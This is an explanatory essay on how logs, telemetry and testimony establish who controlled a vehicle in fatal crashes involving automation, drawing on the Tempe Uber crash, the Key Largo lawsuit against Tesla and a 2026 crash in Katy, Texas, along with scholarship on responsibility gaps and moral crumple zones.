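# Establishing who was in control when mixed human and AI actions cause harm

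## What it means to be in control, and what a record can show

People now share many tasks with machines. A car steers while its driver sets the speed, or a program edits a company's files while an employee approves some of the edits. When a joint action harms someone, investigators, insurers and courts have to establish who was in control from whatever records the machine, its maker and its user have kept. Aviation has faced this problem since the first autopilots. AI has made it more common because AI systems carry out more of the steps themselves, and the person often does little more than watch.

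Suppose a car is steering itself down a residential street while its driver presses the accelerator, and it runs onto the pavement and hits a pedestrian. Its data show that the system controlled the steering and the driver controlled the speed. The driver cites the steering and the manufacturer the pedal, and both describe the data correctly. A similar crash happened in Katy, Texas, in June 2026. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates transport accidents in the United States, reports in its preliminary account, *Passenger Vehicle Collision with Residence* (2026), that the driver had engaged the car's assistance system and was pressing the accelerator to the floor.

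More data of the same sort would not end the argument, because "who was in control?" runs four questions together:

1. Whose command produced the movement or action?
2. Who had the duty to supervise?
3. Who could in practice have prevented the harm?
4. Whose design or instructions made the harm likely?

The answers can differ. In the example, the system and the driver each supplied part of the command. The driver had a duty to watch the road if the manufacturer sold the system as driver assistance. Whether the driver could have prevented the collision depends on how many seconds passed between the first sign of trouble and the impact. The design may still have made the crash likely, for example because the system keeps steering at speeds it cannot handle.

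A log is a time-stamped list of events that a machine writes as it runs. It is very good evidence about commands, because commands are events. Duties are norms, so someone has to find them in a statute, a contract or a manual and then compare them with the log. Prevention concerns what would have happened if someone had acted differently, and a log records only what did happen. Designers usually make their choices months or years before the log begins, so the log shows the effects of those choices but seldom the reasons for them.

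### Levels, parties and legal terms

With cars, the duty to supervise depends largely on the level of automation, which SAE International, an engineering standards body, defines on a scale from 0 to 5. At Level 2, according to the NTSB's summary of the standard, the system gives continuous help with steering and speed, but the driver is fully responsible for driving. At Level 3, the system does the driving under set conditions, and the human need not watch the road until the system issues a takeover request. A log entry showing that the driver looked away for twenty seconds therefore records a breach of duty at Level 2, but permitted behaviour at Level 3 if the set conditions were met and the system had not yet issued a request.

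An AI agent is an AI system that carries out a task by taking actions, such as running commands, sending messages or changing files. Its developer is the company that makes it, and its operator is the person or organisation that starts it and sets its task and permissions. Telemetry is data that a product records about its own operation and sends to its developer. So after an accident, a party that may be liable often holds the best evidence. This is one reason to use techniques such as hash chains, which make later changes to a log detectable.

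When several agents are involved, it can be hard to tell even who was in command. One agent may split up a user's request and pass the pieces to agents that other companies built. Anita Srinivasan, writing for the *Berkeley Technology Law Journal*, argues that most such systems don't adequately record the instructions and data passed at each handoff. A plaintiff can then barely show which agent caused the harm, and a court has no evidence for dividing the fault.

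Lawyers use other categories, including negligence and product defect. Negligence is causing harm by failing in a duty to take the care a reasonable person would have taken to prevent it. A product defect is a flaw in a product's manufacture, design or warnings. One accident can involve both, and comparative fault allows a court to divide responsibility by percentage. In 2025, a jury in Miami put 33 per cent of the fault for a fatal crash in Key Largo on Tesla and the rest on the driver. No log contains such a percentage, although there are formal proposals for calculating degrees of responsibility.

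### The Tempe crash

On the night of 18 March 2018 a test car struck and killed Elaine Herzberg, who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. Uber had fitted the car with its own automated driving system, and an employee, Rafaela Vasquez, sat at the wheel to supervise it. Uber gave investigators data and video from the whole trip, so the NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) is based on an unusually full record.

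That record leaves almost no uncertainty about the commands. The system detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before impact and classified her at different moments as a vehicle, a bicycle and an unknown object. With 1.2 seconds left, it determined that a collision was imminent. By design, it then suppressed any response for one second. It sounded an alert and initiated a gradual slowdown 0.2 seconds before impact. Vasquez turned the wheel 0.02 seconds before the car hit Herzberg at 39 mph. Because of a slight communication delay, investigators could not tell whether the slowdown had begun before Vasquez's steering disengaged the system. They compared Uber's data with data stored by the car's factory-fitted Volvo modules, and the two agreed on how the vehicle had moved.

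The investigators also needed Uber's rules to judge whether Vasquez had done her duty. Her job required her to watch the road. Uber trained its operators to keep their hands hovering over the wheel and a foot above the brake, and it banned phones. *Navigating Autonomous Vehicles Levels*, a comment in the *Arizona State Law Journal*, classes the car as Level 3, and someone who knew only the level might infer that she was free to look away.

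A camera facing the driver's seat showed Vasquez looking down towards the bottom of the centre console for 34 per cent of the time that the car was moving on public roads. Her last downward look began six seconds before impact and lasted five. The phone was outside the camera's view. Vasquez told investigators that she had put her personal phone in her purse and that just before the crash she was using the car's mounted tablet, which showed the route and let operators flag unusual events. But the tablet recorded no touch in the last 19 minutes, and records that the police obtained from streaming companies showed her account playing a television show throughout the drive. Because the video proves only where she looked and the streaming records prove only that a show was playing, the finding that her phone distracted her required both, as well as the tablet data that ruled out her explanation.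 No single party held all of this evidence.

Investigators needed tests to answer the third question, whether Vasquez could have prevented the death. They went to the site at the same hour as the crash and found that a person could see considerably more than the footage from the car's forward-facing cameras suggests. Herzberg appears in that footage only about two seconds before impact, which makes the crash look nearly unavoidable. Four days after the crash, a police officer drove the same car towards a colleague who stood in dark clothes with a bicycle, and could make the colleague out when the car was 637 feet from the point of impact. The NTSB also calculated that Vasquez had a clear line of sight from the moment the system first detected Herzberg, at a distance of 350 feet, and concluded that an attentive operator would likely have had time to avoid the crash or make it less severe.

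The evidence supports little more than "likely." The officer was driving at 5 mph and knew what to look for, while Vasquez was travelling at about 45 mph on a route she had already completed 73 times with the system engaged. The NTSB described her distraction as a typical effect of automation complacency, the decline in attention that sets in when a system mostly works. The tests mainly show what a perfectly alert person could have done, which is different from what one can expect of a person in that seat.

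The log showed the effects of design flaws, but the investigators had to look elsewhere for the causes. Uber's engineers had not designed the system to account for pedestrians who cross outside a crosswalk. The system also discarded an object's tracking history each time its classification changed, so it could not predict Herzberg's path. Uber had arranged for Volvo's automatic emergency braking to switch off whenever Uber's system was driving. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of Herzberg's walk, assuming ideal sensors. In those simulations, its braking avoided the collision in 17 cases and cut the impact speed to under 10 mph in the other three. Some months before the crash, Uber had also reduced the crew of each car from two people to one. Its managers said that they spot-checked the cabin videos, but Uber could not document how often because it recorded only the checks that found an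 infraction.

The NTSB named the operator's failure to monitor the road and the system as the probable cause. It listed Uber's weak risk assessment, ineffective oversight of operators and lack of measures against complacency as contributing factors. Under the agency's rules, these findings do not assign fault, and a federal statute keeps its reports out of civil suits for damages.

### Blame and the nearest human

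Only Vasquez, the backup driver, faced criminal charges. Polk (2019), the chief prosecutor of neighbouring Yavapai County, reviewed the file because Maricopa County's prosecutors had a conflict of interest, and wrote that there was "no basis for criminal liability for the Uber corporation". Polk gave no reasons in the letter, but warned that the collision video probably misrepresents what happened and recommended an expert analysis of what the person in the driver's seat would or should have seen. Vasquez was charged with negligent homicide in September 2020. In July 2023 she pleaded guilty to endangerment and received three years of supervised probation (Newsday, *The backup driver in the 1st death by a fully autonomous car*, 2023).

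Elish (2019) named this pattern in *Moral Crumple Zones*, which already used Tempe as an example. The paper describes how people may pin responsibility on a human who had only limited control over an automated system. The term refers to the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. In a moral crumple zone, the nearest human absorbs the blame, which protects the technology. Elish attributes part of this to how regulators certify autopilots. An autopilot counts as working correctly as long as it gives the pilot the specified time to take over. Anything that goes wrong after the handover is then formally the pilot's error, even if the handover itself was the problem. *Unsafe at any AUC* (2026) extends the idea to a nurse who has to check a medical chatbot's recommendations and is blamed for failing to catch a dangerous one.

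The Tempe crash fits the description only in part. Vasquez was looking away from the road for most of the last six seconds, and she probably had time to act, which is more control than the term suggests. Uber also faced some consequences, since it soon settled with Herzberg's family. The early reaction does fit the description. Within days of the crash, when the video clips were circulating but the software failures had not yet been made public, Tempe's police chief told a reporter that Uber was probably not at fault and declined to rule out charges against the operator.

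One reply to Elish is that people do not go easier on machines. Meier, Wylie and Laham (2025), in *Who's to Blame?*, gave 628 participants short accounts of harm to which a human and a machine, each acting autonomously, had both contributed. The participants put more blame on whichever agent had violated a norm, whether human or machine. Results for supervised cars are less consistent. Research by Peng Liu and colleagues, described in the Society for Risk Analysis' *People Blame a Vehicle's Automated System More Than Its Driver* (2021), found that people blamed the automation and its manufacturer more than the driver. But in *Blaming humans in autonomous vehicle accidents* (2018), people blamed the machine less than the human when both had made an error, which is the same pattern as in Tempe.

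These experiments are evidence against a general bias in favour of machines. They are weaker evidence against Elish's argument, because the experimenters told participants who had done what, and the public has no such account after a real accident. Elish expects moral crumple zones to form mainly in the immediate aftermath of a publicised accident. Her counterexample is the Therac-25, a radiation machine that gave patients massive overdoses in the 1980s. Months of inquiry had traced those accidents to the software before they became public, and the press blamed the computer rather than the technician.

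### Whether anyone had control

A different worry is that nobody may be responsible at all. Matthias (2004), in *The responsibility gap*, starts from the premise that responsibility requires control, which means that a person must know the relevant facts and be able to choose among alternatives. The manufacturer of an ordinary machine transfers control to the operator by specifying in the manual what the machine will do. The operator is then responsible for the result if the machine behaves as specified, and the manufacturer is responsible if it does not. This arrangement fails for a machine that keeps learning in use, because it changes its own rules after leaving the factory. Matthias imagines an adaptive lift that strands an executive on the 34th floor for half an hour, so that he misses a meeting and a large sum is lost. Neither the manufacturer nor the building's owner could have predicted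 this, so if responsibility requires control, it would be unjust to hold either of them responsible.

Kiener (2024), in *AI and Responsibility*, replies that there are too many responsible people, not too few. On his account, a person is answerable for a harm if they caused it and had an obligation to guard against harm of that type, even if they were not at fault. A lorry driver who runs over a child through bad luck still owes the parents an explanation. When an automated lorry does the same, the engineers, testers, compliance staff, interface designers and users may all meet both conditions. Answerability is an obligation to explain oneself and falls short of blame, so someone who agrees with Matthias that nobody deserves blame for the lift could accept everything Kiener says. But the shift is useful for an accident inquiry because it identifies people who have to account for their part,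 and the inquiry can compare their accounts with the records.

How much records can help depends on the kind of responsibility gap. *What responsibility gaps are and what they should be* (Veluwenkamp, 2025) proposes splitting the concept into epistemic responsibility gaps, where it is hard to identify who is to blame, and control misalignments, where control is not distributed as it should be. Good records narrow an epistemic gap, but they can at most expose a control misalignment, which has to be fixed by changing the design. Uber's system relied on its operator to prevent a collision that the system could not prevent itself, and the log shows that the alert came 0.2 seconds before impact.

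## The Key Largo crash: crash data held by the manufacturer

After the Tempe crash, Uber gave investigators its data and video. In *Benavides v. Tesla*, a lawsuit over a fatal crash in Key Largo, Florida, the plaintiffs instead spent about a year and a half trying to get the most important file about the crash. Tesla told them that the car had never sent it, but the file had been on the company's servers since the crash.

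### Autopilot steered and the driver accelerated

On the night of 25 April 2019, George McGee was driving his Tesla Model S along Card Sound Road, a poorly lit two-lane country road. He had switched on Autopilot, a driver assistance (Level 2) system that keeps the car in its lane and regulates its speed. Autopilot limits the car to 45 mph away from highways, but McGee pressed the accelerator and sped up to 62 mph. Then he dropped his phone and reached down for it. The car ran a stop sign at a T-junction, hit a parked Chevrolet Tahoe and pushed it into a couple standing nearby. The crash killed Naibel Benavides Leon, who was 22, and seriously injured her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo.

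Both sides agreed on most of this before the trial. The agreed facts appear in the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Florida's *Omnibus Order on Motion for Summary Judgment and Daubert Motions* (2025), in which Judge Beth Bloom decided which claims should go to a jury. The car detected the stop sign, the end of the road, a pedestrian and the Tahoe, but it sounded no alarm for any of them and never applied its emergency brakes. About 1.65 seconds before the collision, Autopilot aborted and displayed a visual alert without giving a cause. At 62 mph a car covers about 150 feet in that time. Both sides accepted that Autopilot was at least partly engaged as the car approached the junction, because McGee had pressed the accelerator by no more than 20 per cent and Autopilot stays on at that pressure.

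The data therefore show that, as in the Katy crash, the system steered and the driver set the speed. The parties disputed the third basic control, braking. They disagreed over whether McGee's foot on the accelerator had temporarily switched off Autopilot's control of speed and braking, and also the car's separate automatic emergency braking. Judge Bloom treated this as a question of fact for the jury.

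McGee provided information that the sensors could not. He told the emergency operator that he had dropped his phone and had not been looking. He later acknowledged that he would have had a clear view of the junction from at least 1,000 feet away, or about 11 seconds at his speed, and that nothing had prevented him from acting. Both sides agreed that a driver doing a Level 2 driver's job could have avoided the collision or made it less severe. McGee also testified that he knew the car was not self-driving and that stopping at the sign was up to him, but he had expected the car to stop for a parked vehicle.

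### What each side made of the data

Tesla argued that McGee was driving. In a motion filed after the trial, Tesla (2025) said that he had overridden the cruise control for at least the last 20 seconds, or more than a third of a mile, and that the car had detected his hands on the wheel the whole time. It said that no other car in existence would have stopped while its driver was pressing the accelerator. The plaintiffs argued that Autopilot was still controlling the car's movement despite the pressure on the pedal, and that it should have warned McGee or braked once it had detected the obstacles. Both accounts are selective. Tesla says little about the fact that the car kept steering, as designed, while McGee pressed the pedal. The plaintiffs give little weight to the fact that the car was travelling 17 mph above Autopilot's limit only because McGee had overridden it.

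Both sides used the data on McGee's hands. Autopilot checked for hands on the wheel to determine whether a driver was attentive. Tesla took the steady signal to mean that McGee was asserting control. The plaintiffs took it as evidence that the monitoring did not work, because McGee had kept one hand on the wheel while he felt around for the phone with the other. They said that Tesla should have used a camera to monitor the driver. Uber's test car had one, but in Key Largo the best evidence that the driver was looking down was his own confession. If McGee had lied or been killed, the hand signal could not have settled the question, because it was also consistent with an attentive driver who failed to stop.

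Even the number of warnings depends on when the count starts. Tesla counted one audible and four visual warnings in the last 75 seconds. According to the facts the court treated as undisputed, McGee received an alert that the cruise control would not brake while he was accelerating, and no others before the crash. The timestamps put that alert 66 seconds before impact, and he then drove through the whole approach to the junction without hearing another. If both accounts are right, and one of Tesla's five warnings accompanied the abort, the remaining three came in the nine seconds before the braking alert.

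The two sides also disagreed about what it meant for the car to have "detected" the Tahoe. Alan Moore, an expert for the plaintiffs, said that a warning or braking at the moment of detection would have left enough time to avoid the crash or at least reduce the speed of impact. Tesla replied that the detection came from software running in "shadow mode", which gathers road data for future features but is not connected to the brakes or steering. The emergency braking system was connected to the brakes but was meant only for vehicles ahead in the same lane. Tesla said that extending it to objects outside the lane would have made the car brake for things that were not there.

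A log of detections cannot resolve this disagreement, because it records what some part of the software detected but not which parts could act on it. Establishing that requires knowledge of the design, and the developer has far more of it than anyone else. Mary Cummings, the plaintiffs' other main expert, could not tell whether Autopilot had suppressed the emergency braking or the braking had failed by itself. Moore accepted that the angle of the parked car, the lighting and the speed, among other things, probably explained why the braking had not triggered. He considered this a design flaw, and Judge Bloom allowed him to tell the jury so. Tesla said that none of the top-rated 2019 models it tested could have avoided the collision. This was relevant but not decisive, because under Florida law a design can be defective if it is less safe than an ordinary consumer would expect, and the plaintiffs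 did not need to name another car that would have stopped.

Older telemetry was more useful for judging responsibility than the data from the last few seconds. In the three months he had owned the car, McGee had collected 23 "strikeouts", in which Autopilot shuts off because the driver has been inattentive. He frequently got around a strikeout by pulling over, shifting into Park and back into Drive, and switching Autopilot on again. On the drive that ended in the crash, he had already had one strikeout and five audible warnings, and he was one chime away from another strikeout. These records count against both McGee, who had ignored a long series of warnings, and Tesla, which had recorded the misuse but had not given him more training or significantly restricted his use of the system.

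The plaintiffs also objected that Tesla let drivers use Autosteer, the steering part of Autopilot, anywhere along Card Sound Road, although the owner's manual said it was only for highways and limited-access roads. The 45 mph limit implies that the software could detect that the car was not on a highway, and Moore argued that Tesla could have used the same information to make Autosteer unavailable there. Tesla answered that in a Level 2 car the driver decides when to use which features. In the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Florida's *Omnibus Order on Parties' Motions in Limine*, which settled what evidence the jury could hear, Judge Bloom let Tesla rely on the SAE levels, even though the company did not use them in its advertising.

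It is unclear whether a stricter system would have saved Benavides Leon. Cummings thought a later recall remedy, which suspends drivers who repeatedly misuse Autopilot, would probably have prevented the crash, since McGee would probably not have had access to Autopilot that day. But she conceded that nobody could know whether he would have picked up his phone in a car without Autopilot. Moore argued more modestly that a driver who has to steer is likely to be more alert. This is plausible, and the court thought it was reliable enough for a jury, but no data from the actual drive could confirm it.

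Judge Bloom threw out the claims of defective manufacture and negligent misrepresentation. She let the claims of defective design and failure to warn, and the request for punitive damages, go to trial. She reasoned that an injury can have several causes under Florida law, so McGee's admissions did not make him the only one responsible.

### How Tesla overlooked the file

A Tesla makes its own record of a serious crash. The U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Florida's *Sealed Order on Motion for Rule 37 Sanctions* (2025) explains how the record normally travels:

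1. The car's computer gathers the relevant data into a single archive, which Tesla calls a snapshot.
2. The car compresses the snapshot and sends it to Tesla over the air.
3. Tesla's system adds the snapshot to an index under its board ID, a number unique to that car's Autopilot computer.
4. The system unpacks the snapshot and distributes the files across Tesla's servers, where they carry a second identifier, the trip ID.

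Tesla can use these files to make an "augmented video", which shows what the car's systems were detecting, processing and commanding before the crash. It is about the closest thing to a record of control that such a car produces. Only this video shows whether the software had detected the Tahoe; ordinary camera footage would show just that the Tahoe was there.

Benavides Leon's family sued in April 2021 and Angulo in August 2022, and the court combined their cases. The plaintiffs began asking for the crash data and the augmented video in May 2023, during discovery, when each side in an American lawsuit must hand over relevant evidence the other requests. Tesla found footage from the forward-facing camera and some diagnostic logs. It said it could find neither the board ID nor the trip ID on its servers, and concluded that the car had never sent the snapshot. It also told the plaintiffs that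 it had no access to the car's computers, which it understood the Florida Highway Patrol had.

At a hearing in March 2024, a magistrate judge told Tesla to produce any further log data and augmented video that existed. The two sides could not agree on how to put this instruction in writing, and they returned to court in May. Tesla again said it had already produced all the log data it had. If the only copy of the snapshot had been on Tesla's servers, the search would probably have ended there.

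In August 2024 the plaintiffs obtained the car's two computers from the Highway Patrol, and both sides inspected them together on 30 October. Tesla retrieved and handed over more log data but again produced no snapshot. The plaintiffs gave the data from the Autopilot computer to their own experts, who recovered the entire snapshot and found that the car had sent it to Tesla after the crash. Tesla then admitted, five and a half years after Benavides Leon's death, that it had had the data since discovery began.

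The late material included two minutes of radar data, which the plaintiffs said would prove that the car had detected the Tahoe from more than 350 feet away, a little under four seconds before impact. Their experts used the snapshot to make their own augmented video. Moore relied on the logs and the video for his opinion that the car had detected the obstacles and done nothing. Without the late material, the plaintiffs would have had much less evidence of what the car detected. They could probably still have gone to trial, since their complaints about driver monitoring and about the roads where Autopilot worked rested largely on other evidence, including the owner's manual and McGee's strikeouts.

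### The ruling on the missing data

The plaintiffs alleged that Tesla had indexed the snapshot correctly and that someone had later gone into the servers and tried to delete it. They also alleged that the company had talked a Highway Patrol investigator out of asking for the snapshot, and had tried to delete or overwrite the copy in the car's computers once the plaintiffs had access to them. They asked for a default judgment, which would have made Tesla lose without a trial. Failing that, they asked the court to treat it as established that Autopilot was defective and unreasonably dangerous.

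Rule 37 of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure permits such sanctions when a party disobeys an order to produce evidence. Courts usually impose the most severe ones only if the failure was wilful or in bad faith, it harmed the other side's case, and no milder sanction would be adequate. Tesla maintained that it had searched diligently and made a reasonable mistake or, at worst, a negligent oversight. It argued that it had no reason to try the "unconventional and untested" recovery methods of the plaintiffs' consultant, and that its offer to cover the plaintiffs' expenses was enough.

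On 14 April 2025 Judge Bloom granted the motion in part. She found a "negligent failure to timely locate and produce evidence" that Tesla had possessed since the start of the litigation. She ordered the company to repay all the plaintiffs' fees and costs, including lawyers' and experts' fees, that were reasonably related to producing, evaluating and testing the snapshot and the augmented video. She noted that Tesla might already have paid much or all of this.

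Judge Bloom refused the heavier sanctions. She was not persuaded that Tesla had wilfully withheld information or deliberately tried to destroy evidence. She also found that the delay had not damaged the merits of the plaintiffs' case, because they had all the data they requested by three months before the trial and their experts had been able to use it.

The court found that the plaintiffs had not met the exceptionally high bar for proving bad faith. Tesla went further when it wrote after the trial that the court had found "no coverup". The order also does not explain why Tesla's searches found neither identifier. The company might have searched badly, its system might have failed to index the snapshot, or somebody might have removed the entry. An outsider could not tell which of these happened. A tamper-evident history of changes to the index could help, but Tesla would normally hold that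 history too.

### The cover-up story

The accusation of deliberate concealment continued after the order. According to Tesla, three of the plaintiffs' witnesses at the trial in the summer of 2025 testified only about the handling of the data. After the verdict, Cummings told the press that she thought the jury had awarded punitive damages because of Tesla's "cover up of a lot of the data", which she said bordered on criminal.

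The October 2025 sanction for wilful conduct that some articles attribute to this case comes from a different lawsuit, in a Florida state court, about records of underbody impact tests. Law360's *Tesla Faces Case-Ending Sanctions In Fla. Fatal Crash Suit* reports that the family of a 19-year-old woman who died in a crash asked the state court for case-ending sanctions, alleging that Tesla had repeatedly refused to hand over those records. The judge in *Benavides* considered the accusation that Tesla had deliberately hidden Autopilot data and did not find it proved, but someone who combines the two cases would conclude that a judge had.

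### The verdict and the appeal

Crash suits against Tesla often end in dismissal or settlement before they reach a jury, according to Fortune (2025). Tesla's usual strategy has been to blame the driver. Marquette Law School's *Tesla to Face Jury Trial over Autopilot Defects* notes that this had worked in the first trial over a fatal crash linked to Autopilot, in which the driver had been drinking. In Key Largo, the victims were bystanders, and McGee, the driver, was not a defendant because the plaintiffs had sued him separately and settled. The jury therefore had to assign him a percentage of the fault even though it could not award damages against him.

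In August 2025 the jury found McGee 67 per cent responsible and Tesla 33 per cent, as Marquette Law School's *Jury Awards $242 Million in First Verdict Against Tesla* (2025) reports. Tesla had put all the blame on McGee, the nearest human, much as Elish would predict. These percentages determined how much compensation Tesla owed. The law firm Hanson Bridgett gives the full compensatory damages as $59 million for Benavides Leon's parents and $70 million for Angulo. Tesla's 33 per cent share came to $19.47 million for Benavides Leon's estate and $23.1 million for Angulo, the sums that appear in CarComplaints' *Benavides v. Tesla*. The jury added $200 million in punitive damages, which Tesla had to pay alone, for a total of $242.57 million. The division of fault therefore affected less than a fifth of what Tesla owed. Tesla had turned down an offer to settle for $60 million before the trial,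 according to Electrek (2026).

At the end of August, Tesla asked Judge Bloom to overturn the verdict or order a new trial. One of its main arguments was that the dispute over the data had prejudiced the jury. The plaintiffs' claims were for strict liability, which depends on whether the product was defective, not on how reasonably the manufacturer behaved. Tesla argued that what it did with its files after the crash could not make the car any more or less safe. It said that the plaintiffs had introduced the evidence only to obtain punitive damages, and that the judge had ruled it irrelevant to those damages after the jury had heard it. She had nevertheless refused to declare a mistrial or give the jury a corrective instruction, and had let the plaintiffs argue in closing that Tesla's handling of the data showed a "consciousness of guilt" about the alleged defects.

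The plaintiffs' closing argument has a reasonable basis. A company that expects its data to clear it has every reason to produce them, so concealing them suggests that it expects the opposite. But a company that loses a file through carelessness reveals nothing about what it thinks the file contains, so Judge Bloom's own finding in April gives Tesla's complaint some force. Her finding, however, concerned sanctions that would have decided the case without a trial, and a jury may weigh evidence that is too weak to justify those. No one can tell how much the data dispute contributed to the award. The jury had also heard a great deal about other Autopilot crashes and about statements by Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, and Cummings's remark to the press was an outsider's guess about the jury's reasoning.

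Judge Bloom rejected the motion in a decision made public on 20 February 2026. She wrote that the evidence "more than supports" the verdict and that Tesla had raised no new arguments for setting it aside (Insurance Journal, *Judge Upholds $243M Verdict Against Tesla Over Fatal Autopilot Crash*, 2026).

Tesla's appeal, No. 26-10858, is before the federal appeals court that covers Florida, Alabama and Georgia. The attorneys general of those three states filed a brief supporting Tesla on 9 July 2026, according to the Chinese news site 凤凰网 (Ifeng, 2026), which was relaying an Electrek story. They asked the court to reverse the judgment or at least limit the punitive damages to three times the compensatory damages, which they say is the maximum under Florida law. Tesla had argued in its motion that this limit applies to the compensatory damages left after the reduction for McGee's fault. That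 would cut the punitive award from $200 million to about $128 million and make it depend partly on the jury's finding that Tesla was 33 per cent at fault.

### Who can check the developer's word

The plaintiffs could show that Tesla was wrong because a second copy of the data had survived in the car's computers, outside Tesla's control. After more than five years, their experts could still recover the file without the company's help. In Tempe, the NTSB had a comparable check in the data from Volvo's factory-fitted modules. If a fire or a scrapyard had destroyed the computers in McGee's car, Tesla's statement that no snapshot had arrived would have been almost impossible to refute.

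The court had to rely on Tesla on matters besides the missing file. In their motion for sanctions, the plaintiffs accused the company of telling the court that Autopilot had not been engaged before the accident. By June 2025, when both sides had the data, nobody disputed that it had been at least partly engaged. The plaintiffs also said that Tesla had claimed to be unable to make the augmented video while it was producing such videos for two cases in California. Judge Bloom did not rule on each of these accusations separately. But for most of the lawsuit, only Tesla could fully answer whether Autopilot was on, which is the first question to ask about who was in control.

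Cars should still send their data to the manufacturer. An uploaded copy survives even if the car is destroyed, and a manufacturer that collects data from many cars can notice patterns that no single owner would see. The problem in *Benavides* was that only Tesla could search its servers. Tesla told the plaintiffs and the magistrate judge the result of a search they could not repeat, and it had the most to lose from a different result.

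The sanction did little to change that position. Repaying the plaintiffs' costs puts them roughly back where they would have been, apart from the lost time, but a company that searches carelessly pays only if someone finds the file it missed. Harsher penalties would encourage more careful searches, but if an employee overlooked an entry in an index, they could also make a company lose a case it deserved to win. American federal courts prefer to decide cases on their merits, so they reserve those penalties for bad faith, which is hard to prove against the party that holds the evidence of it. The EU's revised product liability rules instead let a court presume a defect when a defendant fails to disclose relevant evidence as ordered.

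Plaintiffs also have to be able to fund the case to that point. *Benavides* involved a death, a severe injury and a wealthy defendant, so it made sense for the plaintiffs' lawyers to pay for forensic experts and several rounds of hearings before knowing what the computers contained. After a crash that causes a broken wrist, few lawyers would spend that money to look for a file that the manufacturer says it never received.

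## Katy and Tongling: drivers who took over before the crash

Tesla's data on the Key Largo crash did not come to light for more than five years, but after a crash in Katy, Texas, a Tesla executive published some of the data within three days. On the evening of 19 June 2026, a Tesla Model 3 ran off the end of a residential street, broke through the brick wall of a house and killed Martha Avila, who was 76. The driver, Michael Butler, was making deliveries for DoorDash and told police that the car had been driving itself. On 22 June Ashok Elluswamy, Tesla's head of AI, wrote on X that Butler had overridden the self-driving mode by pressing the accelerator to 100 per cent. According to the post, which ABC News' *Family sues Tesla after woman killed by vehicle allegedly in self-driving mode* (2026) quotes, Butler had reached 73 mph and still had the pedal down after the crash.

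### How the system could be both engaged and overridden

The NTSB's preliminary report of 15 July supports part of each account, though the two seem to contradict each other. It states that Butler had Full Self-Driving (Supervised) engaged at the time of the crash, but had manually overridden it beforehand by pressing the accelerator to 100 per cent. It also states that the car was going faster than 70 mph on a street with a 30 mph limit.

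Full Self-Driving (Supervised), or FSD, steers, accelerates, brakes, changes lanes and obeys traffic signals, but Tesla classes it as Level 2, so the driver remains responsible throughout. The system is engaged from when the driver switches it on until something switches it off, and it can stay engaged while the driver overrides one of its commands. With ordinary cruise control, for example, a driver who presses the accelerator to overtake exceeds the set speed, but cruise control stays on and returns the car to that speed when the driver lifts off. McGee overrode Autopilot this way in Key Largo, pressing the accelerator lightly enough for it to stay on.

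If FSD keeps steering even when the accelerator is fully pressed, the software was steering in Katy while Butler set the speed. The NTSB has not yet confirmed this, or whether the car tried to warn him or brake. According to court documents summarised in ABC7 Chicago's *Man charged with manslaughter after Tesla crashes into Texas home, killing woman* (2026), the car was supposed to turn left, but it sped up and the steering wheel turned right. The summary leaves open whether Butler or the software turned the wheel.

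Some of the press coverage simplified this. Bloomberg News' *NTSB Opens Probe Into Fatal Tesla Crash in Texas* (2026) paraphrased Elluswamy as saying that the system was not engaged at the time of the crash, although in his post, quoted in the same article, he said only that Butler overrode it. Condon (2026), in *Runaway Tesla that crashed into a grandmother’s living room*, correctly reported the finding about the accelerator, but the headline added that a human was steering, which the NTSB had not found. Butler's own account was also incomplete, because he told paramedics that the car was on "Autopilot", which was roughly true of the mode, but did not mention the accelerator.

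### What pedal data cannot show

Investigators from the sheriff's office downloaded the crash data. According to the court documents, the accelerator was fully pressed within the last six seconds, and the car continued straight at 73 mph. Butler did not brake or try to turn away, and the car had no mechanical fault. Reuters' *Tesla driver charged with manslaughter over crash into Texas home* (2026), citing the arrest affidavit, adds that he had not touched the brake in the last minute. This is good evidence that he floored the accelerator, but people do that for very different reasons.

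Butler may have pressed the accelerator on purpose. He gave written consent for a search of his car and phone, according to Engadget's *Tesla driver charged with manslaughter for Texas crash that killed a woman*, and investigators found Google searches such as "tesla fsd too timid". A driver who thinks the software is too slow has a reason to press the accelerator, but that is a weaker explanation for holding it to the floor while heading for a house.

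Butler may have mistaken the accelerator for the brake. A driver who makes this error often presses harder when the car fails to slow down, which would leave the accelerator fully pressed and the brake untouched. Elluswamy presented the accelerator still being down after the crash as evidence against Butler, but it is at least as consistent with a driver who thought he was braking. Butler could also have been confused about which functions the car was still controlling.

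Butler told investigators that he had changed the music on the touch screen and eventually "passed out", and that the last thing he remembered was driving on Highway 6 in self-driving mode. He denied having felt ill and had no history of seizures. Tests found no sign of a seizure, stroke or heart attack, and no alcohol or street drugs. These results make several causes of a collapse less likely, but someone can faint or fall asleep without leaving any sign that a hospital could detect. For his account to be true, his foot must also have pushed the pedal to the floor and kept it there while he was unconscious, which is possible but needs more support than his word.

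More detailed data could narrow this down. A log that recorded the pedal's position many times a second would show whether he pressed it suddenly or gradually, and the force on the steering wheel might show whether he was holding it. Video of the driver would help most, as it did in Tempe, but the NTSB's preliminary report does not mention any.

### The manslaughter charge, the lawsuit and the federal inquiries

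Prosecutors charged Butler with manslaughter on 1 July. In Texas this means causing a death recklessly, by consciously disregarding a substantial risk. An impatient driver who floored the accelerator in a residential street could meet that definition. A driver who confused the pedals or lost consciousness without warning probably would not. The criminal case therefore depends on why Butler pressed the accelerator, which the pedal data don't show. By mid-July he had not entered a plea, according to ABC News' *Driver in deadly Tesla crash pressed accelerator to 100% before hitting house* (2026). He was still in jail on a $150,000 bond, and Covering Katy News gave his next court date as 10 August.

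Avila's daughter and son-in-law sued both Tesla and Butler on 23 June. They claim, among other things, that the automation failed to detect the end of the road and stop. The pedal data help Tesla, but similar data did not clear it in Key Largo. The family can argue that a car should not respond to a floored pedal at more than twice the speed limit with a house ahead. Tesla can reply that the driver is there to correct the software and must be able to override it. A car that won't accelerate because of a software error about the road could also kill someone.

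Ryan Zehl, the family's lawyer, pointed out that Tesla had the data, since its executive was quoting them, while the family had none. He planned to request the "collision snapshot", the same kind of file that Tesla overlooked in the Key Largo case. The family is in a better position than the Key Largo plaintiffs were, because public investigators obtained data from the car within weeks.

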